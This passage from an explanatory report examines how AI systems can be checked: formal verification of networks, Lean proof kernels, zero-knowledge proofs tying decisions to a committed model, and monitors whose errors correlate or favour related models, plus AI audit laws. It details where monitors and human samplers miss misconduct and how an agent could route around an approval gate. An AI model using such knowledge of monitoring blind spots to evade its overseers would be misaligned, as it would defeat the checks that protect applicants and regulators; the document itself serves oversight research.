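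Privacy is harder to reconcile with monitoring. A complete log of the bank's agent contains applicants' debts, incomes and letters, and the monitor reads all of it. An AI company's monitor may also read its customers' source code or business emails. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how organisations collect, keep and redact evidence. Redaction often does no harm when the monitor checks a fixed rule. The bank can check its rule about credit data from the type of data, the destination and the approval, without storing the size of anyone's debt. But a monitor that looks for misconduct nobody anticipated needs the text of the emails to notice that something is wrong. The bank could let the monitor read the full text once, delete the text of unflagged records after a few weeks and give staff access only to flagged ones. It then couldn't recheck the deleted text when it learned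 of a new kind of fault.

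## What can be proved about an AI system?

Audits and monitors give evidence about the cases they examine, while a mathematical proof can cover every case, including those nobody has tried. For example, the bank might want to prove that a larger debt never raises an applicant's score.

### The limits of automatic proof

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a lending program would ever approve anyone. Someone could take any program that has nothing to do with lending, add an instruction to approve everybody once it finishes, and give the result to the checker. The new program approves people only if the original finishes, so the checker would show whether the original finishes or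 runs forever. Alan Turing had already proved in the 1930s that no program can determine this in every case.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Accountable Algorithms* that no form of testing can establish a property for all possible programs, but that tests can establish specific properties of restricted classes of programs, especially programs designed for such testing.

A trained network performs a fixed number of calculations for each input and then stops. Its inputs have a limited range and a limited number of digits, so in principle someone could run it on every possible input. But if an application form has 20 fields with 100 possible values each, there are 10⁴⁰ possible applications, and a computer that scored a billion of them per second would need more than 10²³ years. The obstacle for a fixed model is therefore computing time. Rice's theorem is more relevant to an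 agent that writes and runs its own programs with no limit on time or memory.

Some methods are cleverer than trying every input, but they can be slow too. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) shows this for networks whose neurons compute a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero. The problem is to determine whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. If someone finds such an input, anyone can confirm it by running the network. Problems whose solutions are this easy to confirm form a class called NP, and Katz and colleagues proved that this one is *NP-complete*, meaning at least as hard as any other in the class.

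The idea of the proof is to turn logic puzzles into networks. In a puzzle called 3-SAT, each variable is either true (1) or false (0), and each condition involves three of them, such as "x or y or not z". One neuron can check this condition:

max(0, 1 − x − y − (1 − z))

The result is 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. A network that adds up the outputs of such neurons, one per condition, gives 0 only when its input solves the puzzle. A few more neurons rule out fractional inputs. A program that could quickly verify every network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

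The P versus NP question is whether a quick method exists for solving NP-complete problems, and it remains open. Most computer scientists believe there is none, though no one has proved it. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons for this belief: many people have looked for a quick method without success, and finding one would solve every problem in NP at once.

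Researchers used to rely on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to argue that many problems need exponential time. It held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows roughly as

n × log log n ÷ √(log n)

For very large n, this is smaller than any fixed multiple of n. But for a puzzle with a million variables, it is still about 0.7 × n, even before any constant factor, so the discovery does not make large puzzles easy. Hardness claims that rested on the hypothesis have lost their support, but they may still be true, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). He also notes that the algorithm does not speed up some other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT creates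 too many variables. It may not speed up verifying networks either, for the same reason.

If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, someone can hide flaws that no feasible test can detect, in some cases even with full access to the model's parameters.

### Verifying small networks

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many actual networks are easier. *Formal verification* means proving with a computer that a system has an exactly stated property for every input in a given range. The invented loan model with two neurons can show how this works:

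score = max(0, income − 2 × debt) − 1.5 × max(0, income − 60)

Suppose the bank wants to prove that everyone with an income of 40 to 80 and a debt of 0 to 10 scores at least 20. A verifier could start by working out the range of each step:

1. The first neuron's output lies between 20 and 80.
2. The second neuron's output lies between 0 and 20.
3. The score therefore lies between 20 − 1.5 × 20, or −10, and 80.

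These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. The −10 combines the first neuron's lowest output, which requires an income of 40, with the second neuron's highest, which requires an income of 80. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. For incomes up to 60, the second neuron outputs zero, so the score is at least 20. For incomes above 60, the formula simplifies to 90 − 0.5 × income − 2 × debt, which is at least 30. The verifier has proved the claim for every applicant in the range without scoring any of them.

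Every neuron that can be either zero or active may double the number of cases to check. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as a major obstacle to verifying networks this way. The Reluplex algorithm reduces the growth by postponing the split into cases. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), it temporarily lets a neuron's input and output be inconsistent, repairs inconsistencies as it goes, and splits into cases only where necessary. Reluplex can often ignore many of the neurons' zero-or-active conditions, according to *DeepSafe* (2017).

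Katz and colleagues tried the algorithm on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network uses five measurements, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, to choose one of five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". The researchers proved that none of the 42 networks they checked would advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, approaching and within a certain range of distances. They also found an input that violated another desired property, and developers could then run that input and investigate.

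An annual competition shows what sizes of network researchers now try to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes 3,618 problems involving 553 networks, and the table gives some examples.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 seconds |
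| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 1.7 minutes |
| Image classifier (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 1.7 minutes |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes |

Researchers in the field proposed these problems and their time limits, and a tool that runs out of time gets no points. The competition has included VGGNet16 since 2022, and it was still the largest network there in 2026. Commercial large language models are about a thousand times bigger or more. The properties are also narrow. A typical proof shows that small changes to a particular photograph can't change its label, but it doesn't cover other photographs.

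Recent progress includes better tools and a wider range of properties they can handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an edition in which all tools used standard formats and hardware of equal cost. In 2026, a new format let users state properties that compare several runs of a network, which the bank needs for its claim about debt. An AI coding agent, directed by two researchers, wrote the second-place verifier in two months.

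A proof also depends on how the verifier models the computer that runs the network. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues had to revise the competition's rules because an input could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. In the bank's case, a difference of 0.0001 matters only for an applicant whose score is almost exactly at the threshold. The bank could avoid the problem by proving its claim with a small margin.

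These methods can probably handle the bank's model, which has a few dozen inputs. A language model that reads application letters is too large for them, and it is hard even to describe the range of letters that a proof should cover.

### Checking answers instead of models

People can sometimes trust a large model's output without understanding or verifying the model, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Mathematics is the clearest example.

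In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. If a step concludes "B" from "A" and "A implies B", the kernel confirms that the proof has already established both and that the two A's are identical. MIT lecture notes describe everything outside the kernel, including code written by language models, as "untrusted search". A model can find a proof by any means, however opaque, because the kernel rejects any proof containing a step that doesn't follow.

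In October 2026 the company Axiom Math used this method on the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean code in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the kernel checked every logical step. While translating the published proof, the project had to depart from it in 34 noteworthy places, most importantly in the argument for one of the main theorems.

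Someone who wants to rely on the theorem has to trust the kernel and check that the formal statement is the right one, but doesn't need to read the rest of the 43.1 million lines or know how the agents chose their steps.

Checking requires little insight but can take a lot of computing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory, and that the job needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), a newer checker can go through Lean's main library, which is smaller at 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

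Kernels can contain bugs. In July 2026, a false proof got past two independent checkers because of separate bugs, both since fixed (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). The newer checker comes with a formal proof that rules out programming mistakes of this kind, although the compiler that turns it into a working program could still have faults. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how mathematicians used the newer checker in November on an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

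The same approach works for some software. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote a widely used compression library and proved the new code correct for every possible input. This suggests a practical way to limit an agent that nobody can verify. If every email from the bank's agent had to pass through a short program that checks for a loan officer's approval, the bank could prove that this program never lets an unapproved email through. The bank wouldn't have to prove anything about the agent's model, but it would have to ensure that the agent had no other way to send email and no way to create approvals.

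### The need for an exact statement

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to decide whether the statement expresses what they meant. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false in Lean because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

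An expert notices this mistake quickly. But the statement of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November Xena had not yet met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions for some of the groups. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that formal proofs of AI-discovered attacks on ciphers are also highly sensitive to how someone words the theorem, so human experts often have to check them.

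Proving that an AI system is fair requires a definition of "fair", but the word has several reasonable definitions, which can conflict. Suppose 50 percent of one group of borrowers will default, and 20 percent of another. In each group, the bank's model flags 80 percent of the future defaulters, and 80 percent of the people it flags do default, so recall and precision are the same for both groups. But the model wrongly flags 20 percent of the reliable borrowers in the first group and only 5 percent in the second.

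If the bank removed this difference, recall or precision would become unequal, unless its model stopped making mistakes. A program could prove any one of these equalities for a given list of past borrowers, but it couldn't determine which the law should require. Other exact statements are easy to agree on but too weak. For example, the bank might prove that changing an applicant's recorded sex never changes the score, but the model could still penalise a career break.

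"Safe" is harder still to define for a language model, because nobody has a formula that separates harmful text from harmless text. Proofs are more useful for narrow rules, such as the one about unapproved emails, than for the broad qualities people usually want from an AI system.

### Proving which model made a decision

An applicant may have a simpler worry, that the bank didn't use the same model for everyone. If the model is secret, the bank could show a regulator one model and use another, or change the rules for a particular person. Kroll and colleagues proposed a way to rule this out without publishing the model. They wanted to guarantee "procedural regularity", which means that an organisation applies the same procedure to everyone and doesn't design it to disadvantage particular people. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes the result as a log of decisions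 whose integrity the public can verify.

Suppose the bank uses the four-parameter formula from the beginning:

score = b + w₁ × income + w₂ × existing debt + w₃ × age

An applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 10 and an age of 40 applies for a loan. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Commitment.** Before it accepts applications, the bank computes a short code C = H(W, r) and publishes it. W stands for the model's parameters and its approval threshold, r is a long random number, and H is a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length.
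2. **Decision.** The bank runs the model on the applicant's data, x, and sends the result, y, which is a refusal.
3. **Zero-knowledge proof.** The bank also sends a file showing that it knows values of W and r that produce the published code C, and that the model with these values gives y for x. A *zero-knowledge proof* reveals nothing beyond the truth of this statement.
4. **Verification.** The applicant runs a public program on C, x, y and the proof. It accepts the proof only if everything matches.

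The commitment prevents the bank from replacing the model later without publishing a new code, because the bank can't feasibly find a second model with the same code. Outsiders can't work out the parameters from the code. The random number prevents them from guessing likely parameters, hashing each guess and comparing the results with the published code.

It may seem impossible to prove a calculation without showing it. The bank's software first writes the calculation as a list of equations:

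m₁ = w₁ × 50

m₂ = w₂ × 10

m₃ = w₃ × 40

score = b + m₁ + m₂ + m₃

The software adds equations for the comparison with the threshold and for the hash function. In many proof systems, it then encodes all values as polynomials so that two of them are identical only if every equation holds. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the verifier compares them at one random point out of about 2²⁵⁵, the chance of missing a difference is less than one in 10⁷⁰. One false equation among a million therefore exposes a false proof. Random numbers mixed into the polynomials prevent the disclosed values from revealing the parameters.

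The applicant can also catch a mistyped income, because the proof would be valid only for the wrong figure. But the proof contains no reasons for the refusal, and it doesn't show that the model is accurate or fair, because an unfair model would also pass if the bank applied it consistently.

Zero-knowledge proofs also can't hide what the outputs reveal. If the bank told people their exact scores, four applicants with suitably different data could pool their data and scores and solve for b, w₁, w₂ and w₃. Proving only that the score was below the threshold reveals much less.

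The method is more valuable when combined with an audit, because it can show that the bank still uses the model the examiner studied. The bank can privately give W and r to the examiner, who can then compute the code. If it matches the published one, the audit applies to every decision that comes with a valid proof for C. A court could run the same check years later. The method could also help enforce the European ruling that applicants are entitled to the principles a company "actually applied". *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* uses similar tools to let the public audit whether a government followed secret rules, with records that nobody can back-date.

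### What these proofs cost

When Kroll and colleagues wrote, such proofs were practical only for small calculations. A later project, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, let regulators choose which guarantees they wanted about a model, but it covered only logistic regression, which is about as simple as the loan formula. According to the summary, the proofs can be small and quick to verify but still take a lot of computation to produce.

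Researchers have since produced proofs for much larger models. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang produced one for a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, and the proof was less than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (2025) reduced the time for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to under 25 seconds.

At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 loan decisions a day would take 250 hours of computing, or more than ten machines running around the clock. This might be practical for mortgages but not for every action of an agent that acts often. The bank could instead commit to all its decisions and prove only those a regulator picks at random, but this would leave some uncertainty about the decisions that weren't picked.

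Checking which model is running takes less computation with trusted hardware. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner can't read or change. The chip computes a hash of the software and model it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The applicant's program checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the bank published. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that this kind of protection on Nvidia's H100 chips slowed typical language model requests by less than 7 percent. But the applicant has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in such chips.

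Outsiders can test a service without the company's cooperation by comparing its answers with those of a reference copy of the model. Language models' answers vary by chance, so this requires many samples. If the reference model recommends approval for a certain application 70 percent of the time and the service does so 60 percent of the time, a tester needs about 350 answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin applied a more sophisticated test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models. At 11 of them, the answers differed detectably from those of the models Meta had released. One possible explanation is that a company rounded the model's parameters to save memory.

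| Method | What it can show | What users must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model gave this output for this input | The cryptography and the verifying program | Seconds to many minutes of computing per output |
| Trusted hardware | A certain chip loaded the committed model | The manufacturer and the chip's security | Suitable chips and slightly slower answers |
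| Statistical test | Many answers resemble those of a reference model | The tester, and that other users get the same service | Many requests and a copy of the model |

Statistical tests can detect that a service has replaced its model, but they can't prove anything about a decision to refuse one applicant. Trusted hardware is currently the most practical choice for large models. For a small loan model, a zero-knowledge proof is feasible and requires less trust in other companies than trusted hardware does.

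### Dependence on cryptography

Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and signatures from trusted chips mostly depend on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve. Nobody has proved that these problems are too hard for the systems in common use. A proof that P equals NP, with a fast enough algorithm, would break all of these systems, and a much smaller discovery can break one of them.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

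It isn't publicly known whether the weaknesses affect zero-knowledge proofs. Many of the most compact proof systems rely on elliptic curves, a type of mathematics also common in internet security, while others need only a hash function. A bank that adopted such proofs now would be wise to choose a system it can replace, preferably one that doesn't depend on the older methods. Newer mathematics isn't automatically safer. In July, Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers.

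The damage would depend on which property failed. If outsiders could extract the parameters from old commitments or proofs, the bank would lose its trade secret, even for models it had stopped using. Designers can prevent this with commitments that no amount of computing power can reveal. But with such commitments, a dishonest bank with unlimited computing power could change the parameters after committing to them, so protection against this still depends on a mathematical problem being too hard to solve in practice.

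If the bank could forge proofs, applicants could no longer rely on new ones, and old ones would become less certain too. As the joint announcement points out, the newly discovered weaknesses have always existed, so anyone who found them earlier could already have used them. An organisation that needs evidence to last for decades, such as a court, should therefore also have an independent body keep a sealed copy of the model.

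## Who checks the checking tools?

The bank uses a monitor because its lending agent is too complex for the staff to follow. But such monitors are usually large language models too. If complexity is a reason not to trust the agent unchecked, it is also a reason not to trust the monitor unchecked. A second monitor that checked the first would raise the same doubt, and so would every monitor after that. Philosophers call this endless chain a *regress*.

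People who rely on automated checks propose three ways to check the checkers. Each checker can be simpler than what it checks, until one is simple enough for a person to verify. Several checkers that make different mistakes can be used together, so that one catches what another misses. Or people can do the final check by examining samples of the work.

### Simpler checkers

Proof checkers such as Lean's kernel are the best example of a simple checker, because people can read the kernel or prove it correct. People can check the bank's program, which blocks emails that lack a loan officer's approval, in the same way. It is only a few dozen lines long, so nobody needs another AI system to verify it, and the chain of checkers can end there.

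This works only where somebody can state the rule exactly, and nobody can write an exact rule for when a letter to an applicant is misleading. A small checker can also be hard to trust. A linear probe is just a weighted sum, but its weights come from training, and reading them doesn't show which cases the probe will miss.

A weak checker is especially unreliable if it marks answers by comparing them with its own. If a judge model would answer 80 percent of a set of questions correctly, it would give a perfect model a score of only 80 percent, because it would mark the model wrong wherever their answers differed. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Judges underrated models that were more accurate than themselves, and overrated less accurate ones because they accepted wrong answers that they shared. Lean avoids this problem because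 it can check each step of a proof without having to find the proof.

### Several checkers with different weaknesses

Suppose the bank's agent produces 1,000 bad records, and each of two monitors misses 20 percent of them. The bank investigates a record if either monitor flags it, so a bad record gets through only if both miss it. If the monitors' mistakes are independent, the second misses 20 percent of the 200 records that the first missed, and 40 get through. If they miss the same records, all 200 get through, as they would with only one monitor.

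Most pairs of monitors fall somewhere between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this:

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two monitors' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. This correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the monitors miss exactly the same cases. If both miss rates are 20 percent, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16 × ρ.

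| Correlation | Share that both miss | Bad records that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 40 |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 82 |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 98 |
| 1 | 20% | 200 |

The two middle correlations come from an experiment in which Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether statements were true, and used probes to read each model's judgements from its activations. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family, such as two versions of Llama, and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In the bank's example, choosing monitors from different families would catch 16 more bad records. Reducing each monitor's miss rate from 20 to 15 percent instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, would catch about 29 more.

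In the experiment itself, mixing families made even less difference. Both members of a pair accepted the same false statement 9.8 percent of the time when they came from the same family, and 8.9 percent of the time when they came from different families. With another type of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9 percent against 8.4 percent for same-family pairs. A bank choosing between a more accurate second monitor and one from a different family would therefore usually do better with the more accurate one. Either second monitor would also add false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless records, and these mistakes are independent, the two together wrongly flag almost 10 percent.

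Monitors bought from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. To find out how often two monitors make the same mistakes, the bank would have to test both on records with known faults.

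Adding many more models helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judge models. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

For k = 9, the result is about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would equal only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 independent votes. On 5.1 percent of the items, all nine judges were wrong, which would almost never happen if they were independent.

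A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but nobody could have told which one without knowing the answer. Instead of taking a vote, the bank could investigate whenever any of its monitors raised an alarm, but it would then have to investigate every monitor's false alarms.

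These studies used exam questions and short statements. Monitors that read long records of an agent's work may have errors that overlap more or less than those in the studies. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors are more closely related when one model judges text that another has written.

They also describe a way to expose some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. The bank could ask two monitors, separately, whether an officer approved an email and whether the email went out without approval. A monitor that answers yes to both questions must be wrong about one of them, and if both monitors do so, they share a mistake. In the experiment, up to 37 percent of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions of this kind were enough to prove at least 11 percent false. But the method can't rule out shared mistakes, because if both monitors get both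 questions wrong, their answers don't contradict each other.

### Models that judge their relatives

Buying its agent and its monitor from the same company would be convenient for the bank, but the monitor would share mistakes with the agent and might also favour its work.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that when models ranked answers to medical questions, every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. This was true even of the Chinese model Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1 percent of judgements. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8 percent of the bias.

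Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether AI judges favour answers from other models in their own family. They collected 9,312 judgements by four open models, none of which judged its own text. Some families write better answers, so a judge could choose its own family more often without being biased. The researchers therefore compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. In all four families, the related judge gave those answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the unrelated judges did.

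Familiarity may explain much of this preference. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word, as text from other families. When the researchers took predictability into account, the measured preference shrank by 61 percent, although they don't claim to have proved the cause. Familiarity would also explain why hiding the writer's name reduces the preference so little. However, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

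The judges' choices also depended on the order of the answers, which is a more basic fault. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the judges chose a different winner in 55.4 percent of cases. Anyone who uses a model to compare two texts can test for this in minutes.

These results are only indirect evidence about monitors, because preferring one of two honest answers is different from overlooking misconduct. METR's experience with an analysis model that often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying is closer to the bank's situation. The bank would be prudent to use a monitor from another company, as long as it is at least as accurate, but shouldn't expect the two systems' mistakes to be independent.

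### People who check samples

A human reviewer may provide a more independent check on a model than another model does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3. A court or an employer can also question human reviewers about their decisions and hold them responsible, which it can't do with a model.

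But people are unreliable reviewers of machine output. In the experiments on apartment and car prices, seeing how the model worked made people worse at noticing its large errors, and explanations didn't help them reject wrong advice. Specialists also disagree. When Awuni and colleagues had two language technology researchers compare pairs of chatbot answers, the two agreed on only 66.5 percent of 400 pairs. Some of this disagreement is a matter of taste, since both answers may be good. Still, an organisation that tests a monitor against one person's verdicts is partly measuring how well the monitor matches that person's habits.

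People can also hand over routine checking gradually. Suppose a clinic's AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, and physicians check its work in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

In the first stage, a physician can stop a wrong prescription, but the later stages can only reveal it after the patient has received the drug. If physicians find no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true error rate is probably below 3 percent, and if they find none in the first 500, it is probably below 0.6 percent. These limits assume that the physicians notice every mistake. If they notice only half, the limits double to about 6 and 1.2 percent.

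The weekly sample's chance of catching a mistake depends on its size. Suppose 1 percent of prescriptions are wrong, and a physician checks 50 a week and recognises half of the mistakes. The chance of finding a mistake in a given week is 22 percent (1 − 0.995⁵⁰), rising to about 92 percent over ten weeks. If only one prescription in 10,000 is wrong, even a physician who recognised every mistake would have only a 23 percent chance of finding one in a year. Weekly samples are therefore suited to noticing that a system has become generally worse, but not to catching rare mistakes.

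The clinic could limit the harm from mistakes the physicians miss by letting the AI choose only from a short list of low-risk treatments. A simple program can enforce the list, so this protection doesn't depend on the physicians' attention. The clinic could also test the physicians by adding prescriptions with known mistakes to the sample they review and counting how many they catch.

Experts disagree about how much such sampling can achieve for the most advanced models. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't appear to expect scrutiny. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, objects that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, because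 sampling is a good way to estimate how often known kinds of mistakes occur, but somebody has to construct test cases to find out how a system would behave in a new situation.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

If the bank draws the sample, employs the reviewers and decides what to publish, an applicant has little reason to trust the result. An outside auditor can help, but the same doubt applies to the auditor.

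Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, propose a system modelled on financial auditing, in which the law requires AI audits and professional auditors carry them out to set standards under government oversight. The government would then be the final check, and voters and courts can hold it to account. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that reputation keeps financial auditors honest, since the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of the fraudulent energy company Enron. The example also shows the weakness of relying on reputation, because Andersen lost its business only after the false accounts had done their damage.

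In July 2026, Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to place safety and disclosure duties on large AI developers. It went further than the other two by requiring an outside audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California followed on 9 September with two laws about the auditors themselves.

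| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Large developers must have an outside audit every year | Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register | The state sets criteria for recognising expert "independent verification organizations" |
| Date | From 1 January 2028 | From 1 January 2029 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
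| Does it require companies to have audits? | Yes | No | No |
| Who may pay the auditor? | The developer | The audited company | The assessed company, at market rates |
| Main limit on payment | No payment that depends on the result | Reasonable compensation only | No payment that depends on the result |

The Illinois audit requirement covers only large developers, which the law defines by the same model size and $500 million revenue threshold as California's SB 53. The developer chooses the auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

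These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. The state could prevent this by choosing the auditor and charging the developer for the work. Illinois already plans to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law, so a similar fee for audits seems feasible.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require auditors to work on its premises. It must publish the audit report within 30 days, but it may first remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, as long as it describes and justifies what it removed.

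Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can achieve as little as one who has none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. The Illinois audit rules don't mention interviews with staff.

Closer access can make auditors less independent. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish their findings and access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Chiodo warned that evaluators who make friends with the staff will find it harder to criticise them, and the law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Anthropic would also keep the right to remove sensitive or proprietary information from the findings. Amodei says the company couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects politics and commercial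 interests to influence what it removes.

California's registration law is meant to limit such ties. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) prohibits auditors from evaluating systems they helped build and from using staff who worked on the same matter for the audited company in the past year. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with that company for 12 months after the audit. The final version prohibits them from seeking or accepting one only while working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes for a job there still has a reason to be lenient.

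Auditors may also depend on tools from the companies they examine. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that OpenAI provided free computing for METR's Hugging Face investigation. METR couldn't have analysed so many transcripts without this help, and it relied partly on a model from the same family as those it was investigating. California's ban on auditors evaluating their own work doesn't address this problem, although its general rule against relationships that impair independence might. Public funding for auditors' computing would address it more directly and let them choose a different company's model.

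### Keeping pace without becoming a formality

Even an independent auditor may be too slow. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. At that rate, about three would come out between annual audits, and findings about an older model might not apply to them.

Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing different things at different intervals. Tests of a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, while a company's access controls, logging and procedures for approving releases change more slowly. An annual audit can therefore reasonably check whether the company monitors every internal use of its agents and whether anyone responds to the alarms. However, good procedures are only indirect evidence of how a particular model behaves, so somebody still has to test each important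 release.

There may also be too few auditors. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the state was regulating AI audits before standards and qualified auditors existed, according to a California Legislature analysis of AB 1405. Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. The objection is a good reason to delay the main requirements, as both states have done until 2028 or 2029, but a weaker reason to have none, since few firms will train auditors if audits aren't required.

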